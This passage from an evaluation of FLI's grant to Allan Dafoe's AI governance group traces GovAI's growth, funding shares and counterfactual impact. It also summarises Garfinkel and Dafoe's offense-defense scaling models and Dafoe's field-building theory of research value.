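For AI, they think the infrastructure externality matters most, because AI could improve many industries and its inventors will capture only part of the benefit. Policymakers had focused disproportionately on dependency, particularly dependence on computer chips. These two concerns can also conflict with a third. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking machines, so the United States could gain leverage by refusing to sell them to China. But European and Japanese competitors could take those sales and use the revenue to catch up.

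The grant is more likely to have supported this paper than any other full-length study discussed here. Both authors were named on the grant, and the paper's subject is close to the workstream's wording. GovAI first listed the paper in its 2020 report, which suggests that most of the work was done after September 2018. However, the preprint names no funder, and Ding also held a Stanford fellowship by the time it was finished.

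### When more investment favours the attacker

The other piece of theory concerns the fact that AI, like much software, is cheap to scale up. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to the balance between attack and defence when both sides invest more. Ben Garfinkel was a researcher in Dafoe's group.

One of their models concerns software vulnerabilities. An attacker and a defender both search a system for flaws, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. A flaw that only the attacker has found is a "zero day", which the attacker can exploit. Suppose the system has N flaws, and measure each side's effort, A for the attacker and D for the defender, by the number of flaws it can expect to find. The expected number of zero days is then

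E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The second is the share the defender misses. The results below are for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
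| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At low levels of effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to exploit. Once each has found half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain for it to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in the front until the armies are large enough to defend the whole line.

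The pattern does not always hold. In a model of missile defence that they discuss, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting the missile it aims at. If that chance is one half, each side fires the same number, and every missile that gets through hits its target, then ten missiles produce five hits on average and a hundred produce fifty. More investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, and they doubt that it can.

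Even where the pattern holds, the defender may have to find nearly every flaw to be safe. In a system with a thousand flaws, if both sides find 90% of them, the attacker can still expect 90 zero days. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four. The model also excludes flaws introduced during the search, although programmers add new ones all the time.

Another assumption works in the opposite direction. In the model, the two sides find flaws independently, but sides with similar automated tools may well discover the same ones. If both found the same five out of ten, the attacker would have no zero days instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. When they wrote, human testers could still find flaws that automated tools missed. AI systems have since become far better at finding flaws, so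 the amount of overlap between their discoveries now matters in practice.

The paper's link to the grant is weak, although Dafoe co-wrote it and it fits the workstream well. GovAI listed a manuscript of it in its 2018 annual report, so the authors may have begun before September 2018. The published article and a May 2019 draft both credit the European Research Council and no other funder. In December 2019, the authors summarised the same work in a shorter article for a policy audience, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*.

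*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attack advantage, states have to spend heavily on arms to deter each other, and the wars that do occur are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. A shift towards defence from that point could make states worse off before it makes them better off. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim that a stronger defence always makes war less likely or less harmful.

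## How much the grant contributed to building GovAI

FLI's grant may have helped Dafoe's group grow. The group had five full-time researchers in 2018 and nine in 2020, and by the end of 2025 it was an independent organisation with 40 full-time staff. But it was already about two years old when FLI awarded the grant, and it had a larger funder.

### From Yale to Oxford to independence

Dafoe had planned to start working on AI once he had tenure. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to end conversations about AI with the reassurance that machines were still worse than people at the board game Go. Then in 2016 the AI company DeepMind revealed its Go program, AlphaGo, and he decided he could not wait. He contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at FHI, and they began collaborating.

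A Yale research group on the global politics of AI began the same year. According to GovAI's own history, the Governance of AI Program at Oxford followed in 2017 and the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018.

This sequence explains why GovAI has given two founding dates. On its website, GovAI says Dafoe founded it in 2018. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) dated its founding to "ten years ago", meaning 2016, when the Yale group began. The main change in 2018 was the name, which GovAI said at the time it had adopted partly to signal its growth and its plans to grow further. Dafoe had already used the new name in the 80,000 Hours interview, two months before FLI announced its awards, so the grant is unlikely to have prompted the change. The 2016 date is more useful for judging what FLI contributed, because FLI was funding a group that already existed.

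The core team grew to seven researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020, while the wider network of affiliates and collaborators grew from 16 to 21. In 2019 the group ran its first fellowship for people new to the field. More than 250 people applied, and GovAI accepted five for the summer.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both posts. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, its status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment, so it needed a new structure. It had already been considering becoming a nonprofit, which would have much lower administrative costs, and most of its members worked outside Oxford. When GovAI relaunched that October, Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, was acting director. Dafoe was president and also led a team at DeepMind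 on long-term AI strategy and governance.

One reader of the first announcement objected that DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI, and that a DeepMind employee would help lead an organisation that studies regulation. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, government or academia. The concern was reasonable, since GovAI's work on regulation was becoming more practical. It is weaker now because Dafoe has no formal role in running GovAI.

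After GovAI left Oxford in 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism became its fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that provides legal status for a project with none of its own. By 2024 the sponsor was Effective Ventures. GovAI separated from it that year and set up its own US charity with a UK subsidiary, according to its 2024 annual report (GovAI, 2025). GovAI therefore called 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation.

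Dafoe left the board during the change in 2024, although his Oxford Martin School profile still lists him as a member. He is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind. The job offer that took him away from GovAI may also have protected it, because GovAI would have needed a new home at short notice if it had still been part of FHI when the institute closed in April 2024.

### The other early funders

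Open Philanthropy supported Dafoe's research before FLI. Open Philanthropy's two gifts to Yale were meant to pay for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary and relocation costs while he worked in Oxford. Its later gift to Oxford was for the same research.

In its 2018 annual report, GovAI listed three more awards under the heading of its growth. One was from FLI, and another was from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, for a project with Baobao Zhang, who studies public opinion on AI. The third, from Open Philanthropy to FHI, was far larger than the others but was for the whole institute.

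| Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Yale, for Dafoe's research | $299,320 |
| Open Philanthropy | Oxford, for Dafoe's research | $429,770 |
| FLI | Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme | $276,000 |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | GovAI and Baobao Zhang | $250,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3 million |

The first three awards directly funded Dafoe's work and total about $1,005,000, of which FLI provided 27%. Including the full award shared with Zhang lowers FLI's share to 22%.

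FLI's share is much smaller if FHI's general funding counts. That funding was £13.3 million, or about $17.7 million at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy got for its Oxford gift. Including all of it reduces FLI's share to about 1.5%, but that is too low because FHI had many other projects. If a tenth of the money reached Dafoe's group, FLI's share would be about 9%. GovAI has not said what fraction did.

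FLI had also funded FHI. In 2015 it recommended $1.5 million for the Oxford research centre, more than five times what it later gave Dafoe. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reports that the round awarded $6.5 million in total, so the centre's share was nearly a quarter. FLI made this award before Dafoe contacted FHI, so it was not for his group, but it may have strengthened the institute he joined. A comparison that counts all of Open Philanthropy's money for FHI should also count this award, which raises FLI's share from 1.5% to about 9%.

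Even 27% is probably too high. GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust in 2018 and the European Research Council in 2020, without giving amounts, and the calculation leaves out anything Oxford spent on salaries and offices.

### How a small grant could help build an institution

In September 2020, while the grant was still running, Dafoe published *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, an essay on what funders get from research in his field. He assumes that people such as chief executives, generals or heads of state will at some point make very important decisions about AI. He considers research useful if it produces "assets" that help them decide well. A paper can be an asset, but so can an adviser who understands the problem and has the decision-maker's trust.

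Dafoe contrasts two ways of valuing research. On the "product model", a funder pays for written answers to specific questions, as a government does when it funds work on a vaccine. On the "field building model", most of the value comes from researchers learning about the subject, gaining authority, and training and recruiting others while doing the work. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written product.

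Dafoe's main example is international control of AI. He expected any detailed plan written many years in advance to fail, because so much would depend on the technology and politics of the moment. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his ideas helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But when governments tried to agree on control of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, the outcome also depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials, none of which Wells could have planned for. Dafoe thought it would have been more useful to have experts on hand who could adapt what they knew and had access to the people in charge.

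If Dafoe is right, a list of the papers FLI funded would miss most of what the grant achieved. Grant applications give a different impression partly because, as Dafoe notes in the essay, researchers have an incentive to promise funders concrete results, even if the larger benefits are by-products. He had promised FLI publications, but also workshops and consultations, which are closer to field building.

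The 80% figure is a guess, though, and Dafoe gave no calculation for it. He also directed a group that would benefit if funders believed him. A funder would find the claim hard to check, since a trusted adviser's value may not show until a crisis comes, and may never show if none does. Dafoe accepted that written products matter more once a problem becomes urgent and well defined. GovAI's recent work has moved in that direction, with researchers advising AI companies on the details of their safety policies.

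The grant could have built the group most directly by paying salaries. It came to $92,000 a year over three years, including overhead. Open Philanthropy's Yale gifts were slightly larger and were meant to cover two research assistants and some of Dafoe's own costs. FLI's money could therefore probably have supported one junior post for most of the grant period, or two for a shorter time.

An extra post could have been worth more than its salary if it freed researchers' time. In 2018 Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that lack of time was the main obstacle to his team's research, because building a community and speaking at events took up so much of it. The group's two new project managers that year, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, could take over some of that work. Anderljung is now GovAI's director of policy and research. Leung is the UK prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of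 the UK's AI Security Institute. Both are good examples of the assets Dafoe had in mind, but GovAI has not said who paid their salaries in 2018.

A grant from a second funder can also reassure other donors. FLI's outside reviewers had compared Dafoe's proposal with many others, and a donor without expertise in AI might have found that useful. The grant is very unlikely to have persuaded Open Philanthropy, which had supported Dafoe before FLI did. It might have helped with the European Research Council or with the donors who funded GovAI after it left Oxford, but none of them has said so.

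The grant also did not give Dafoe much more freedom to hire. It made him less dependent on Open Philanthropy's priorities, but FLI paid its grants through universities, so he still had to follow a university's employment rules. GovAI said in its 2021 report that leaving Oxford had made hiring, fundraising and the design of new programmes more flexible. That change was probably more important for its later growth than any one early grant.

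### Whether the group would have grown anyway

GovAI thanked FLI in three annual reports, which is good evidence that the support was real but does not show whether GovAI could have managed without it. In 2019 it thanked FLI and others, "and especially" Open Philanthropy. In its report for 2021, the year in which work on the grant had to end, it named five sources of funding, which did not include FLI.

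There are strong reasons to doubt that the grant had a large counterfactual effect. The group had existed since 2016, and Garfinkel, who now leads it, was there from the start. Open Philanthropy's two direct awards totaled more than two and a half times FLI's. If FLI had turned Dafoe down, Open Philanthropy could have made up the difference for less than 2% of what it gave FHI. If it would have done so, the grant's main effect was to free $276,000 of Open Philanthropy's money for other uses.

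But other funders might not have filled the gap. Open Philanthropy might have wanted Dafoe to find other supporters, or FHI might have preferred to spend its new money on other research. The timing also matters, because one more person makes a large difference to a team of five. If that person helped the group set up the fellowship a year earlier than it otherwise could have, some of the fellows would have entered the field earlier too.

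FLI deserves credit for one of the four researchers GovAI added between 2018 and 2020 if the grant paid for someone who would not otherwise have been there, and for none if Open Philanthropy would have paid instead. One is a fairly generous estimate given the size of the grant, and Open Philanthropy's continued support makes zero quite plausible.

In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, published a paper on "cooperative AI", the study of how to build machines that can cooperate with people and with each other. According to GovAI, the paper led to a $15 million foundation, more than fifty times the size of FLI's grant. But cooperative AI was not one of the four questions Dafoe had proposed to FLI. The grant contributed to the paper only if it gave him time he would not otherwise have had, and he was already working closely with DeepMind, which had its own resources.

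The fellowship is a better test of field building, because GovAI has surveyed former fellows. In 2024 they estimated that, on average, it had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But they were judging their own impact, and GovAI accepted only 36 of 9,700 applicants that year. People selected from so many applicants would often have done well without the programme. The survey also came long after the grant ended, when the fellowship was much larger than the one FLI might have helped to start.

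### GovAI today

GovAI grew fastest after the grant ended. It raised $3.8 million in 2021 for its first years outside Oxford. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Its expenses reached $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025.

The number of full-time staff rose from about 20 at the start of 2024 to 40 at the end of 2025. These figures include visitors and operations staff, so they are not comparable with the five, seven and nine researchers of the early years. The research team had 11 members at the start of 2025 and 17 at the end, which suggests that much of the growth since 2020 has been in training programmes and administration. GovAI hosted 81 fellows in 2025, from 18,000 applications. (Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report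 gives 74, but 81 matches the increase of 125% that GovAI reports.)

In April 2025 GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to London. About 60% of its spending that year was on staff. Its main funders were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Jeffrey Ding, who was named on the FLI grant, now sits on the board. For 2026 GovAI planned to open an office in Washington, host about 100 fellows and expand its research team by 25–50%.

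FLI's grant would cover about eight days of GovAI's spending at its 2025 rate. In 2018, when the group had only five researchers, the same money could have paid for a researcher for most of three years.
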